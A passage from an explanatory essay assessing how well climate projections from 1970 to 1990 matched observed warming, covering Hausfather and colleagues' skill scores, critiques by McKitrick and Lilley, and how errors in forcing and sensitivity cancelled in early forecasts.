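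The adjustment did not improve the results of the 1970s models. Apart from the 1971 projection, which had an unusually low sensitivity, they mostly had implied TCRs at the high end of the observed range. The five such models that Hausfather and colleagues name have an average implied TCR skill of 0.61, which corresponds to roughly 40% too much warming for a given forcing. Models that leave out the ocean's delay would be expected to err in this direction. Yet four of the five projected temperatures in line with observations, because their forcing was too low.

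Gavin Schmidt wrote in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that 14 of the 17 projections were "statistically indistinguishable from what actually occurred". That count is correct for implied transient climate response (TCR), after the adjustment for forcing, but it is ten when the temperatures themselves are compared.

### How much "consistent" proves

A projection can be consistent with observations because it was accurate or because the observations were too uncertain to rule it out. In comments included in *Epstein Audit I*, a blog post about the study by Hausfather and colleagues, the economist Matthew Lilley argued that they had calculated the uncertainty wrongly, making the intervals so wide that almost any model could pass. He also pointed out that the skill score cannot show whether models overestimated warming, because it treats errors in both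 directions alike.

The scores partly support the first complaint. Schneider and Thompson's 1981 projection missed the observed trend by about 24% and failed the test, while the IPCC's 1990 projection missed by about 37% and passed because its shorter record left more room for internal variability. The perfect result for 1990–2001 is less impressive than it looks for the same reason. The skill on implied TCR for the IPCC's 2001 report could lie anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98, so the report could have done worse than a forecast of no change.

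Over longer periods, however, the test could detect fairly small errors. One of the 1981 projections by Hansen's group failed the test of warming over time, with an error of about 23%, so wide intervals cannot be the only reason that other projections passed. The skill scores are more informative than the count of consistent projections because they show the size of each error.

Aerosols create a different problem because they make the observed forcing uncertain. In the illustration above, the implied TCR would be 2.3 °C if forcing had risen by 0.3 watts per square metre per decade, and 1.4 °C if it had risen by 0.5. Implied TCR depends on how forcing changed during the comparison period, so stronger total aerosol cooling would not necessarily alter it much. Aerosol forcing probably changed little between 1970 and the mid-2000s, which limits the uncertainty for that period.

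Hausfather and colleagues also had to use a simple measure of forcing that leaves out the atmosphere's quick adjustments, because some early papers reported no other kind. Schmidt mentions that a watt per square metre from one source may warm the surface more than a watt per square metre from another, but he considers the effect small for projections in which forcing rose at a nearly steady rate.

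The mismatch between the models' air temperatures and the observed sea-surface temperatures also exaggerates the models' warming relative to observations. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that a like-for-like calculation would lower the models' trends by about 7%, give or take 5%. They could not make the correction because the old models' output did not include sea-surface temperatures. The 1988 scenario that Hansen's group considered most plausible warmed 54% too fast, and a 7% reduction would bring that error down to about 43%. The same correction would make projections that ran too cool look slightly worse.

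Implied TCR, like the shortcut formula, fails when forcing levels off. In the lowest of the 1988 scenarios, forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, and dividing the continued warming by almost no additional forcing gives a misleadingly high figure. The skill score on implied TCR was 0.28 for this scenario, against 0.81 and 0.79 for the other two. All three scenarios came from the same model, so the low score reflects the method.

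### McKitrick's criticism

McKitrick published his criticism in January 2020 on Climate Etc., the climatologist Judith Curry's blog. He valued the study for showing how far modellers and the IPCC had overestimated future carbon dioxide, but concluded that it was not informative as an evaluation of climate models.

He also found mistakes in the equations in the study's supplement and differences between the written method and the code, but he doubted that they affected any important result. He reported that Hausfather had promised to correct the write-up.

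A larger objection concerned the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the world for a couple of years. The cooling came early in the comparison period for the 1988 and 1990 projections, so it lowered the start of the observed record and made the trend steeper. McKitrick estimated the effects of volcanoes and El Niño statistically and removed them, which reduced the observed trend for 1988–2017 from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Compared with that trend, the two higher 1988 scenarios and the IPCC's 1990 projection were significantly too warm, and the 1995 projection was significantly too cool.

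McKitrick's adjustment may be too large. His regression included volcanic forcing and an El Niño index but no term for the long-term warming. Pinatubo erupted near the start of the period, when the world was cooler than it later became, so the regression may have attributed too much cooling to the eruption. His own test also found no significant difference between the adjusted and unadjusted trends. The adjustment mainly affects how the 1990 projection is judged, since Hausfather and colleagues had already classed the two higher 1988 scenarios as too warm.

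McKitrick's main objection was to the calculation of implied TCR, which relies on a regression of temperature on forcing. His tests suggested that temperature was trend-stationary, meaning that it returned to a rising line after a disturbance. They also suggested that forcing was nonstationary, so a disturbance in one year carried over into all later years. Regressing one kind of series on the other can produce a relationship that isn't real, or make an estimate look more precise than it is.

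He instead regressed the yearly changes in temperature on the yearly changes in forcing. This made the ranges for the observed TCR so wide that they included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concluded that the records were too short to give a valid TCR and that the precision in the original study was spurious.

Much of that width comes from the alternative method, which McKitrick acknowledged discards a lot of information. Rising forcing warmed the surface by about 0.02 °C a year over these decades, but El Niño and La Niña can shift global temperature by 0.1 °C or more from one year to the next. Yearly changes are therefore mostly internal variability and include very little of the response to forcing.

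It is also doubtful that temperature and forcing behave so differently. In the energy balance equation, a lasting change in forcing produces a lasting change in temperature, so apart from yearly noise, temperature should behave like forcing. Thirty annual values are too few to rule this out. If two nonstationary series move together over the long run, regressing one on the other is legitimate. McKitrick, Vogelsang and Christy (2023), in *Temperature Trends, Climate Attribution and the Nonstationarity Question*, acknowledge that other researchers have argued that temperatures are nonstationary if human forcing dominates the climate. Their paper was a preprint, and two anonymous referees commented on it publicly that summer.

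The result can be checked without the disputed regression. The most plausible of the 1988 scenarios warmed 54% faster than the observations, and its forcing rose 27% faster than the mean observed estimate. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for its forcing, which matches the published skill score of 0.79. By the same calculation, the highest 1988 scenario and the IPCC's 1990 projection warmed 18% and 12% too little for their forcing. Their published scores of 0.81 and 0.86 correspond to similar errors of 19% and 14%.

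The central estimates therefore do not depend on regressing temperature on forcing. The study's confidence intervals remain open to question. Among the critics, Lilley thought they were too wide, while McKitrick thought they were too narrow. Either way, the number of projections that count as consistent is less reliable than the size of their errors.

### The apparent conflict with Lewis and Curry

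McKitrick also doubted the claim that models had generally responded correctly to forcing. He argued that it conflicted with a 2018 study in the *Journal of Climate* by Nic Lewis, a British researcher, and Judith Curry, which found that most of the models in the IPCC's 2013 report were too sensitive.

Lewis (2018), in *Impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data*, summarises the method. Lewis and Curry compared average conditions in 1869–1882 with those in 2007–2016, two periods with little volcanic activity. They estimated the TCR by multiplying F2x by ΔT/ΔF, as in the implied TCR. For the ECS they first subtracted the change in the planet's energy imbalance:

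ECS = F2x × ΔT/(ΔF − ΔN)

Using a temperature dataset that covers the whole globe, they estimated a TCR of 1.33 °C and an ECS of 1.66 °C. The standard British dataset gave 1.20 and 1.50 °C. Their upper limits, at 95% confidence, were 1.9 °C for TCR and 2.7 °C for ECS, and most of the 31 models they examined exceeded both. Lewis concluded that future warming would be 55–70% of those models' average.

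None of the 31 models that Lewis and Curry examined produced any of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues assessed, so the old models could have been about right while the newer ones were too sensitive. The two studies agree, however, that the 1970s models without an ocean responded too strongly to forcing. A model without an ocean delay has a TCR equal to its ECS, which was between 2.0 and 2.4 °C in the five models discussed above. All five exceed Lewis and Curry's upper limit, and Hausfather and colleagues place them at the high end of the observed range.

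The disagreement is about how much the world has actually warmed per unit of forcing. If the 1970s models had a TCR of about 2.3 °C and overestimated warming by roughly 40%, the observations imply a TCR of about 1.6 °C. That figure is rough, but it is well above the 1.33 °C that Lewis and Curry found. *Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C* gives the IPCC's 2021 assessment as 1.8 ± 0.6 °C, a range that includes both estimates.

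Part of the gap may come from the early temperature record, which Hausfather and colleagues did not need. In the nineteenth century, sailors measured sea temperature by hauling up buckets of water, which cooled on the way. Ships later changed from wooden buckets to poorly insulated canvas ones, and researchers must estimate when this happened and how large a correction to make. Cowtan and Jacobs (2020), in *Comment on The Impact of Recent Forcing and Ocean Heat Uptake Data*, tested how much this affects comparisons between two short periods.

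Cowtan and Jacobs compared the observed warming with the average warming of 36 models from the same generation that Lewis and Curry had assessed. From 1861–1880 to 1998–2017, the observed sea surface warmed 0.81 times as much as the air over the sea in the models. With 1901–1920 as the starting period, the ratio was 1.05. Comparing observed water temperatures with the models' water temperatures, instead of their air temperatures, raised these ratios to 0.92 and 1.21. Using every year from 1861 to 2017 gave 1.03, almost exact agreement. Over land, the observed warming was faster than the models' warming in every period they tried.

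They concluded that the data do not show the models warming faster than the real world. Any remaining difference in TCR would have to come from the method, the forcing, or comparing different kinds of temperature. Their test does not determine the TCR, because a model that is too sensitive can still match the observed warming if its aerosols cool the planet too much. Lewis and Curry had considered several of these possible biases in their own study and expected them to be very small with globally complete temperature data.

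Another possible cause is the pattern of warming. In recent decades the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little, which has favoured low clouds that reflect sunlight and has slowed global warming. Most models do not reproduce this pattern. If it fades, the planet will warm more for a given forcing than the historical record suggests.

The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that this effect has raised λ, the heat lost to space per degree of warming, by 0.5 watts per square metre per degree. Applying that correction to Lewis and Curry's ECS of 1.66 °C would raise it to about 2.1 °C, still below the IPCC's 3.0 °C. Lewis (2018) replied to this argument in a separate article, contending that natural variability cannot have made the effect large if the models simulate such variability realistically, and that errors in the models or in the sea-surface data might explain it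 instead. The dispute has continued, and Lewis (2025) answered further criticism in *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research*.

In a note printed under McKitrick's article, Lewis also pointed out that the 1970s models included only carbon dioxide, while since 1970 total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. If such a model matched both the observed carbon dioxide and the observed warming, its TCR must have been more than 50% too high.

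J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection fits this description. It was the only projection from the 1970s in which carbon dioxide rose at about the observed rate, and its skill on warming over time was 0.91. Its skill on implied TCR was 0.41, meaning its response was about 59% too strong. Schmidt gives the same explanation as Lewis, that the model's excessive sensitivity made up for the forcing it left out.

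## What did the models of the 1970s leave out, and why were several still close?

Most forecasters of the 1970s left out the ocean's slowing of surface warming, which made their models warm too much for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Between 1970 and 2000 these two errors roughly cancelled out. Many forecasters also expected carbon dioxide to rise faster than it did, which made up for some of the missing forcing.

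### Forecasts worked out by hand

Some of this work only loosely counts as modelling. Researchers usually took a published figure for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, often from Manabe and Wetherald's single-column model, and applied it to a guess about future carbon dioxide. They could make the forecast without a computer, although the atmospheric physics behind it had needed one.

Manabe made such a forecast in 1970, and so did J. Murray Mitchell, a climatologist with the US weather service. Both forecasts appeared in the proceedings of a 1968 workshop on pollution and used a sensitivity of 2.3 or 2.4 °C. Manabe assumed that carbon dioxide would grow faster than it did, whereas Mitchell's assumption was about right.

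In a two-page paper, *Carbon Dioxide and its Role in Climate Change*, George Benton of Johns Hopkins University (1970), whom Hausfather and colleagues list as "Benson", took from recent numerical studies the rule that 10% more carbon dioxide warms the surface by about 0.3 °C. This rule implies a sensitivity of about 2.2 °C, because forcing grows with the logarithm of the concentration and a doubling equals a little more than seven successive rises of 10%. Benton noted that carbon dioxide was rising by 0.7 parts per million a year and concluded that if this rate continued to 2000, it would cause about 0.6 °C of warming.

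His arithmetic doesn't work. Thirty years at 0.7 parts per million add 21 to a starting level of 320, a rise of less than 7%, which gives 0.2 °C by his own rule. He may have been counting from the nineteenth-century level of 290, which gives about 0.5 °C, but most of that warming would already have happened. More likely he read parts per million as per cent, because a rise of 0.7% a year for 30 years gives 0.63 °C. His published scores fit a projection of 0.6 °C. A projection of 0.2 °C would have scored about 0.4 on warming over time instead of 0.78, so his good result is probably due in part to this mistake.

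William Nordhaus's 1977 paper was about the cheapest way to control carbon dioxide, and he took his emissions from an economic model. He used a climate sensitivity of about 2.0 °C, lower than the others, but the warming he projected was a third too fast. He projected such rapid growth in carbon dioxide that it more than made up for the gases he left out. Dividing the error in warming by the error in implied transient climate response (TCR) suggests that his forcing grew about 10% too fast. His errors in forcing and implied TCR therefore both made the projected warming too fast, whereas the errors of Manabe and Mitchell partly cancelled.

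Hausfather and colleagues scored the projections of 1970 to 1981 as follows:

| Projection | Years compared | Ocean delay | Skill, warming over time | Skill, implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1970 | 1970–2000 | No | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | No | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Benton 1970 | 1970–2000 | No | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | No | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer 1972 | 1972–2000 | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
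| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | No | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus 1977 | 1977–2017 | No | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Schneider and Thompson 1981 | 1981–2017 | Yes | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Hansen's group 1981, fast energy growth | 1981–2017 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen's group 1981, slow energy growth | 1981–2017 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.87 |

### How the errors cancelled

Suppose a model without an ocean warms by 3.0 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and its author expects 0.9 watts per square metre of additional forcing over the next few decades. A doubling produces 3.7 watts per square metre, so the projected warming is 3.0 × 0.9/3.7, or 0.73 °C. Suppose the real climate warms by only 1.8 °C per doubling while the ocean is taking up heat, but the actual forcing is 1.5 watts per square metre. The actual warming is then 1.8 × 1.5/3.7, which is also 0.73 °C. The forecast is correct because two errors cancel: the model's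 response is 67% too strong and the expected forcing is 40% too weak.

The Manabe and Mitchell models both scored well on warming over time, but Manabe's warmed about 49% too much for its forcing and Mitchell's about 59% too much.

Mitchell's forecast is the easier one to analyse because his carbon dioxide was about right. Measured carbon dioxide rose from about 326 to 369 parts per million between 1970 and 2000, a forcing of roughly 0.7 watts per square metre. With a sensitivity of 2.3 °C, that gives a little over 0.4 °C of warming, and the world warmed by about 0.5 °C. Correcting either of his errors alone would have made the forecast worse. Adding the missing gases, which raised the growth in total forcing by more than half, would have increased his projection to about 0.65 °C, while correcting the response without adding the gases would have reduced it to below 0.3 °C.

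In his 2017 review, Hausfather thought that the missing gases made little difference because cooling from aerosols had largely offset their warming since 1970. This is hard to reconcile with the later study, which attributes the low forcing in these projections to the missing gases. The later explanation fits the record better, because aerosol forcing probably changed little over most of this period while methane, nitrous oxide and CFCs continued to build up.

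A model with these two errors would not stay accurate under other conditions. If governments cut methane sharply, forcing from carbon dioxide alone would be closer to the total, and a model without an ocean would run hot. The error from ignoring the ocean would also shrink if forcing levelled off, because the real surface would slowly warm towards equilibrium.

The forecasters deserve credit for getting the direction of the change right. Benton reported that the Earth had cooled by 0.3 to 0.4 °C between 1940 and 1970, and he thought natural causes still outweighed human ones. Anyone extending the recent trend would have projected more cooling. The forecasters projected warming from the physics of carbon dioxide, before observations had shown it.

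### Sawyer's good fortune

In 1972, John Sawyer of the UK Met Office forecast in *Nature* that carbon dioxide would rise by 25% and temperature by 0.6 °C by 2000. A letter to the same journal, *Climate: Sawyer predicted rate of warming in 1972* (2007), put the observed warming from the early 1970s to 2000 at about 0.5 °C and called Sawyer's forecast "perhaps the most remarkable long-range forecast ever made". His is the only projection from the 1970s that scored above 0.8 on both measures.

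Schmidt agrees that Sawyer's projection was the most accurate of the early ones, for both temperature and forcing, but calls this "somewhat fortuitous". Sawyer projected 0.6 °C of warming from 25% more carbon dioxide. That is exactly a quarter of the 2.4 °C sensitivity Hausfather gives for his model, so Sawyer seems to have assumed that 25% more carbon dioxide gives 25% of the warming from a doubling. Because the relationship is logarithmic, it gives 32%, or about 0.77 °C in his model. His shortcut lowered the warming per unit of forcing from 2.4 °C per doubling to about 1.9 °C, which happened to bring it closer to the real climate, where the ocean was delaying some of the warming.

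Sawyer also overestimated the rise in carbon dioxide. Measured carbon dioxide rose by only about 13% between 1972 and 2000, so the forcing from carbon dioxide in his projection grew almost twice as fast as the actual forcing. This excess made up for the gases he had left out. With the measured carbon dioxide, his method would have projected about 0.3 °C of warming.

Sawyer's high score on implied TCR is therefore weaker evidence of good physics than it seems. Comparing warming with forcing can reveal when an oversensitive model's forecast was close only because its forcing was wrong, as with Mitchell, but not when an approximation in the arithmetic made the model look less sensitive than it was.

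### Broecker's verdict on himself

Broecker's 1975 article in *Science* predicted that the cooling of the previous decades would soon give way to pronounced warming. In Broecker's projection, carbon dioxide reached 373 parts per million in 2000 and 403 in 2010, according to *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* by the blogger dana1981 (2011). The measured values were about 369 and 390.

Hausfather puts his model's sensitivity at 2.4 °C and dana1981 puts it at 3 °C. A rule like Benton's, with 0.3 °C of warming for each 10% rise in carbon dioxide, could explain the disagreement, because it gives 3 °C per doubling if warming is scaled linearly and 2.2 °C if it is scaled logarithmically. His implied TCR score of 0.72 fits the lower figure better. It means that the model warmed about 28% too much for its forcing, and the excess would have been much larger with a sensitivity of 3 °C. With a sensitivity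 of 2.4 °C, his carbon dioxide path gives about 0.7 °C of warming between 1975 and 2010, about 15% too much.

Broecker's forecast was numerically good, but he did not think it was a good forecast. In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker (2017) wrote that the warming did follow, in 1976–1977, but that in retrospect his analysis "was flawed". He was also unhappy that the phrase "global warming" in his original paper's title had led people to call him the "Father of Global Warming", a name he felt he had done little to earn.

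In 1975, Broecker had to explain why carbon dioxide had risen for decades without much warming. He proposed that a natural cooling had been hiding its effect and was about to end, and he based the natural cycle on an ice core from Camp Century in Greenland. The cycle was the weak part of his argument, because one site in Greenland is poor evidence for global temperature. Climate scientists also now attribute much of the mid-century cooling to aerosol pollution, which follows no natural cycle. The timing that made his forecast famous therefore depended on a cycle that probably did not exist.

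Mitchell's errors were in quantities that later researchers could measure, so they could separate the response from the forcing and see both errors. Broecker's error was in his reason for expecting the warming to start in the late 1970s. That kind of error doesn't show up in a trend, so readers can find it only by going back to his argument.

### A projection that was far too cool

Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider made the one projection of the 1970s that failed badly. Their 1971 model left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, which should have made it warm too fast, but it captured only about a fifth of the observed warming.

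Its sensitivity was only about 0.8 °C, a third of Manabe and Wetherald's figure. Schmidt attributes this mainly to two omissions in the treatment of radiation. One was the adjustment of the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. More carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, and colder air radiates less, so the planet loses less energy to space. Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1981) calculated the size of this effect in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. In their model, the planet gained 2.5 watts per square metre immediately after a doubling of carbon dioxide. A few months later, the stratosphere had cooled by about 5 °C and the gain had risen to 3.9. Leaving out the adjustment can therefore understate the forcing by more than a third.

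Rasool and Schneider also left out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Warmer air holds more vapour, which traps infrared radiation and also absorbs some sunlight. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that the absorbed sunlight adds about 10% to the vapour's infrared feedback.

The forcing in the 1971 projection was also too low. The projection scored 0.19 on warming over time and 0.42 on implied TCR, which means that its response to forcing was 58% too weak and its forcing grew 55% more slowly than observed. Both errors reduced the projected warming, so neither offset the other. Schneider identified the problem with the radiation calculation in 1975, and he and Starley Thompson published a new projection in 1981.

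### Why the ocean seemed safe to ignore

The 1979 report by Charney and colleagues is best known for estimating that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The White House science office had asked the US National Academy of Sciences for an assessment, and nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The group included the oceanographers Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch, and the report discussed the ocean more than earlier forecasts had.

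According to Charney and colleagues, modellers had until then assumed that heat moves quickly into a mixed layer about 70 metres deep, but so slowly into the water below that the air and the mixed layer reach equilibrium within a decade or so. Most researchers thought that the upper and lower ocean exchanged heat over about 1,000 years. If so, the deep ocean takes up too little heat in 30 years to matter, and a forecast that assumes the temperature adjusts immediately is off by only a few years.

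The 1970s forecasters, or the modellers whose sensitivities they used, were therefore relying on a standard assumption about the ocean, not simply forgetting it. Even the five three-dimensional simulations that the group reviewed, three from Manabe's laboratory and two from Hansen's, followed this assumption. Three of the five had a "swamp" ocean, a wet surface that could evaporate water but store no heat, and two had a mixed layer. None had deeper water. The modellers reasoned that the deeper ocean's heat capacity no longer matters once the climate has reached equilibrium. That is true, but it doesn't help in forecasting the temperature in 2000.

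Charney's group thought that the usual picture left out a body of water between the mixed layer and the deep ocean. In the subtropical gyres, the large circling currents on either side of the equator, winds push surface water together and force it down into the upper thermocline. The group estimated this downward flow at 10 to 20 centimetres a day over more than half of the ocean's surface. At that speed, a layer as thick as the mixed layer sinks in one to two years. Tracer measurements also suggested that the upper thermocline exchanges water with the surface over several decades.

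The group concluded that the ocean's effective heat capacity over a few decades is nearly ten times that of the mixed layer. It said modellers had quite possibly "seriously underestimated" how much heat the deeper water could absorb, and that warming could lag by several decades. A diffusing column with k = 1 gives a similar answer, since the heated water is about five times as deep as a 70-metre mixed layer after 30 years and nine times after a century.

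The delay did not lower the group's estimate of the final warming, but it made the policy problem harder. People might see no clear sign of warming until carbon dioxide had risen enough to make a large change inevitable. In the foreword, the chairman of the Academy's Climate Research Board warned that a "wait-and-see" policy could mean waiting too long.

Some of the evidence for this already existed by the mid-1970s. The report cites tracer studies from 1974, and in 1975 Hans Oeschger's group in Bern published a simple model of how carbon moves down through the ocean. The forecasters of 1970 to 1972 had less evidence about the ocean, and also about the missing gases, since Veerabhadran Ramanathan did not publish his calculation of the greenhouse effect of CFCs until 1975. Nordhaus, writing in 1977, had less excuse than Benton for leaving these out.

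### Simple oceans, around 1980

Climate modellers responded by borrowing Oeschger's simple box-diffusion model from carbon-cycle research. It put a mixed surface layer on top of a deep ocean that mixed by diffusion, and carbon-cycle researchers had already set its diffusion coefficient from tracer measurements. In 1980 Martin Hoffert and colleagues added upwelling.

Schneider and Thompson's 1981 paper, subtitled "Importance of the Transient Response", included the delay in warming caused by the ocean, but its projection still warmed about 24% too fast. It scored 0.82 on implied TCR, slightly below Sawyer's projection, which left out the ocean. The 1981 paper's forcing was towards the high end of what the observations allow.

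Hansen's group published its own projection in *Science* in August 1981. They started with a single-column model of the atmosphere and added the feedbacks one at a time. Doubling carbon dioxide alone warmed the surface by 1.2 °C. Allowing water vapour to increase raised the warming to 1.9 °C, and also letting clouds rise as the air warmed, so that their tops stayed at the same temperature, raised it to 2.8 °C. The group adopted 2.8 °C and estimated that it could be wrong by a factor of two.

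They then tested what the ocean did to the warming that carbon dioxide should have caused between 1880 and 1980:

- with no ocean heat capacity, 0.5 °C
- with a mixed layer 100 metres deep, 0.4 °C
- with diffusion below the mixed layer to 1,000 metres, 0.25 °C

In this model, ignoring the ocean doubled the calculated warming of the past century. The team thought the actual warming was between the mixed-layer and diffusion figures, because a warmer surface would make the upper ocean more stable and slow the mixing.

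The 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, which put sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere, also provided a test of whether the ocean's heat capacity mattered. The model would have cooled by more than 1.1 °C without the mixed layer, but it cooled by 0.2 °C with the mixed layer and by 0.1 °C when diffusion was included as well. The observed cooling was about that size, though natural variability made it hard to measure exactly.

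The team could not determine the climate's sensitivity from the temperature record. They tried sensitivities of 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 °C, and for each one chose the diffusion coefficient that best reproduced the past century's temperatures. The best values were 0, 1.2 and 2.2 square centimetres per second, and all three combinations fitted well. The team judged sensitivities much below 1.4 °C unlikely because they would require a negative diffusion coefficient, which is impossible, and sensitivities much above 5.6 °C unlikely because they would require more mixing than oceanographers thought realistic.

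They projected future carbon dioxide under several assumptions about energy use. They calculated 3 to 4.5 °C of warming by 2100 if energy use grew fast, at 4% a year until 2020 and more slowly afterwards, and about 2.5 °C if it grew slowly. The assumptions made little difference before 2000, so the projection for the next two decades depended mostly on the model. They expected the warming to become distinguishable from natural variability during the 1980s and 1990s.

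### Why the 1981 model warmed too little

On the slow-growth path, the model warmed about 23% too slowly between 1981 and 2017. *Evaluating a 1981 temperature projection* (van Oldenborgh and Haarsma, 2012), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, had already compared the 1981 graph with 31 years of observations and found that it underestimated the observed trend by about 30%. Van Oldenborgh and Haarsma, both at the Dutch weather service, thought this a very good result given the uncertainties of the time, "notably the role of aerosols". They added that it easily beat a forecast of no change or one that extended the earlier trend. In a reply to a reader, van Oldenborgh said that extending the trend gave only 0.2 °C above the baseline for 2012, well below the lowest curve that Hansen's group had drawn.

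Aerosols are unlikely to explain much of the shortfall. The 1981 projections included no growth in aerosol pollution, so an increase would have made the world warm less than projected, not more. Pollution would have had to fall a lot to explain the shortfall, but its global effect probably changed little until the mid-2000s.

Hansen (2020), in *Climate Models vs. Real World*, gives a different main reason, which is that the surface of the single-column model behaved too much like the sea, which warms more slowly than land. The column represented the whole planet but had an ocean at its base, and the team's allowance for land, cutting the ocean's heat capacity to 70%, was not enough. If land warms 1.5 times as much as the sea, as in Manabe and Bryan's simulations, and covers 29% of the planet, the planet warms about 15% more than the sea on average. A model that warmed exactly like the sea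 would therefore show about 13% too little warming.

Another reason, Hansen had earlier told the Australian news site Crikey, was that the model's sensitivity of 2.8 °C may have been slightly low, since he now preferred 3 °C. That would matter less, because raising the sensitivity from 2.8 to 3.0 °C in the shortcut formula, with κ at 0.7, increases the transient warming by about 4%.

The scores are consistent with Hansen's reasons. On the slow-growth path, the 1981 model scored 0.87 on implied TCR, so it warmed about 13% too little for its forcing, which is close to what the land and sea problem would cause. The rest of the 23% shortfall must come from forcing that grew about 11% too slowly, most likely because the projections counted only carbon dioxide, the same omission that affected the 1970s forecasts. Hansen's group had calculated that CFCs, nitrous oxide and methane had already added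 about 0.1 °C of eventual warming, and warned that these gases would add much more if they kept growing.

The fast-growth path scored higher on temperature. Its 0.93 was the best of all 17 projections in the study, but only because two errors offset each other. Its forcing grew at least a quarter faster than observed, and the model warmed 26% too little for its forcing. When forcing rises more quickly, surface warming falls further behind, which lowers the implied TCR. The model therefore scored 0.74 for implied TCR on the fast path, compared with 0.87 on the slow one.

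The three projections of 1981 average 0.81 on implied TCR, compared with 0.65 for the six from the 1970s other than Rasool and Schneider's. Adding the ocean seems to have improved the models' response to forcing, although three projections from two research groups are a small sample. On warming over time the averages are 0.82 and 0.81, so the better physics made almost no difference to the accuracy of the temperature forecasts.

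## Why did the projections of 1988 and 1990 run too hot?

The two best-known overestimates of global warming, published by Hansen's group at NASA in 1988 and by the IPCC in 1990, came from models that included the ocean's delaying effect on warming. Both were too high mainly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the forecasters had assumed, which made the forcing smaller. The NASA model also warmed somewhat too much for a given forcing, most likely because its equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) was too high.

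### The 1988 model and its ocean

Most earlier experiments with general circulation models had doubled carbon dioxide at once and run until the climate settled. Hansen, Fung and colleagues instead changed greenhouse gases year by year, starting in 1958 (*Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model*, 1988). According to RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), these were the first projections of this kind with a general circulation model.

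The model had an ECS of 4.2 °C. Hansen recalls that Jule Charney telephoned four or five times while writing the 1979 report on carbon dioxide, trying to understand why this model's sensitivity was almost 4 °C when Manabe's was 2 °C. Clouds were the largest cause of the difference. Hansen's group already had reasons to think that the true figure was nearer 3 °C, and had used 2.8 °C in its 1981 projection. But the runs took a few years on an old computer, and the group could not change the model partway through.

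The group used its "no surprises" version of the ocean, in which heat diffused down from the mixed layer at rates that varied from place to place. This delayed surface warming, but the model's ocean currents could not respond to a changing climate.

This simplification affected the results in the far south. *Time-Dependent Greenhouse-Gas-Induced Climate Change*, a chapter by Bretherton, Bryan and Woods in the IPCC's 1990 report, compared the NASA runs with two models that simulated moving oceans. The Antarctic warmed about as much as the Arctic in the NASA model, while the other two showed very little warming around Antarctica. The other two were closer to what happened. Hansen reports that the Southern Ocean and the sea southeast of Greenland have since warmed very little or even cooled slightly.

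### Scenarios A, B and C

The team ran the model with three assumed futures. In Scenario A, emissions grew by about 1.5% a year, so the forcing grew exponentially. The team wrote that this must "eventually be on the high side of reality" because resources are finite, although emissions had typically grown faster than that over the previous century. In Scenario B, the forcing rose in a roughly straight line. In Scenario C, drastic cuts in emissions stopped the forcing from growing after 2000. Scenarios B and C also included a large volcanic eruption in 1995, similar to the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico.

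The paper called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three", but its graphs gave Scenario A more prominence. Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* (2008), a critical blog post, points out that Hansen et al. drew Scenario A as a solid line and continued only that scenario to 2050.

Much of the later public argument was about which scenario to test. The projections became famous after Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun. Ten years later Patrick Michaels, a climatologist and critic of the forecasts, told Congress that they had been wrong by 300%. According to RealClimate, he reached that figure using a copy of the graph that was missing Scenarios B and C. Scenario A did fail badly, because its forcing grew 97% faster than the observed forcing, but Hansen and his colleagues had never offered it as their best guess.

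### Dividing the error in Scenario B

Scenario B is the fairest test of the 1988 forecast. Hausfather and colleagues found that it warmed about 54% too fast up to 2017, while its forcing grew 27% too fast, so it had about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. Because the errors in forcing and response multiply, their contributions can be compared using logarithms. On that basis, about 55% of the overshoot came from the forcing and 45% from the model's response.

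The share of the error attributed to the model's excess response is probably too large. That estimate compares simulated air temperatures with measured sea temperatures, and correcting for the mismatch lowers the model's trend by about 7%. This cuts the excess response from 21% to about 13% and raises the forcing's share of the error to about two-thirds.

Even Scenario B's 21% error in implied transient climate response (TCR) is within the uncertainty. It comes from a median skill score of 0.79, but the true score could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.98, so the error could be as small as 2% or as large as 59%. Hausfather and colleagues class the scenario as consistent with observations on this measure.

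RealClimate's 2018 check used a different estimate of the real forcing and a slightly earlier starting point, 1984, when the team began its runs. It estimated that Scenario B's forcing was 20–30% too high. RealClimate then reduced the model's warming of 0.28 °C per decade by 20–30%, to 0.20–0.22 °C, very close to the observed 0.19 or 0.21 °C in two datasets. This reduction was slightly too large, because undoing an overshoot of 20–30% means dividing by 1.2 or 1.3, which gives 0.22–0.23 °C. The corrected model would still have warmed 3–23% too fast, depending on the dataset and the size of the overshoot.

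### Why the gases grew more slowly

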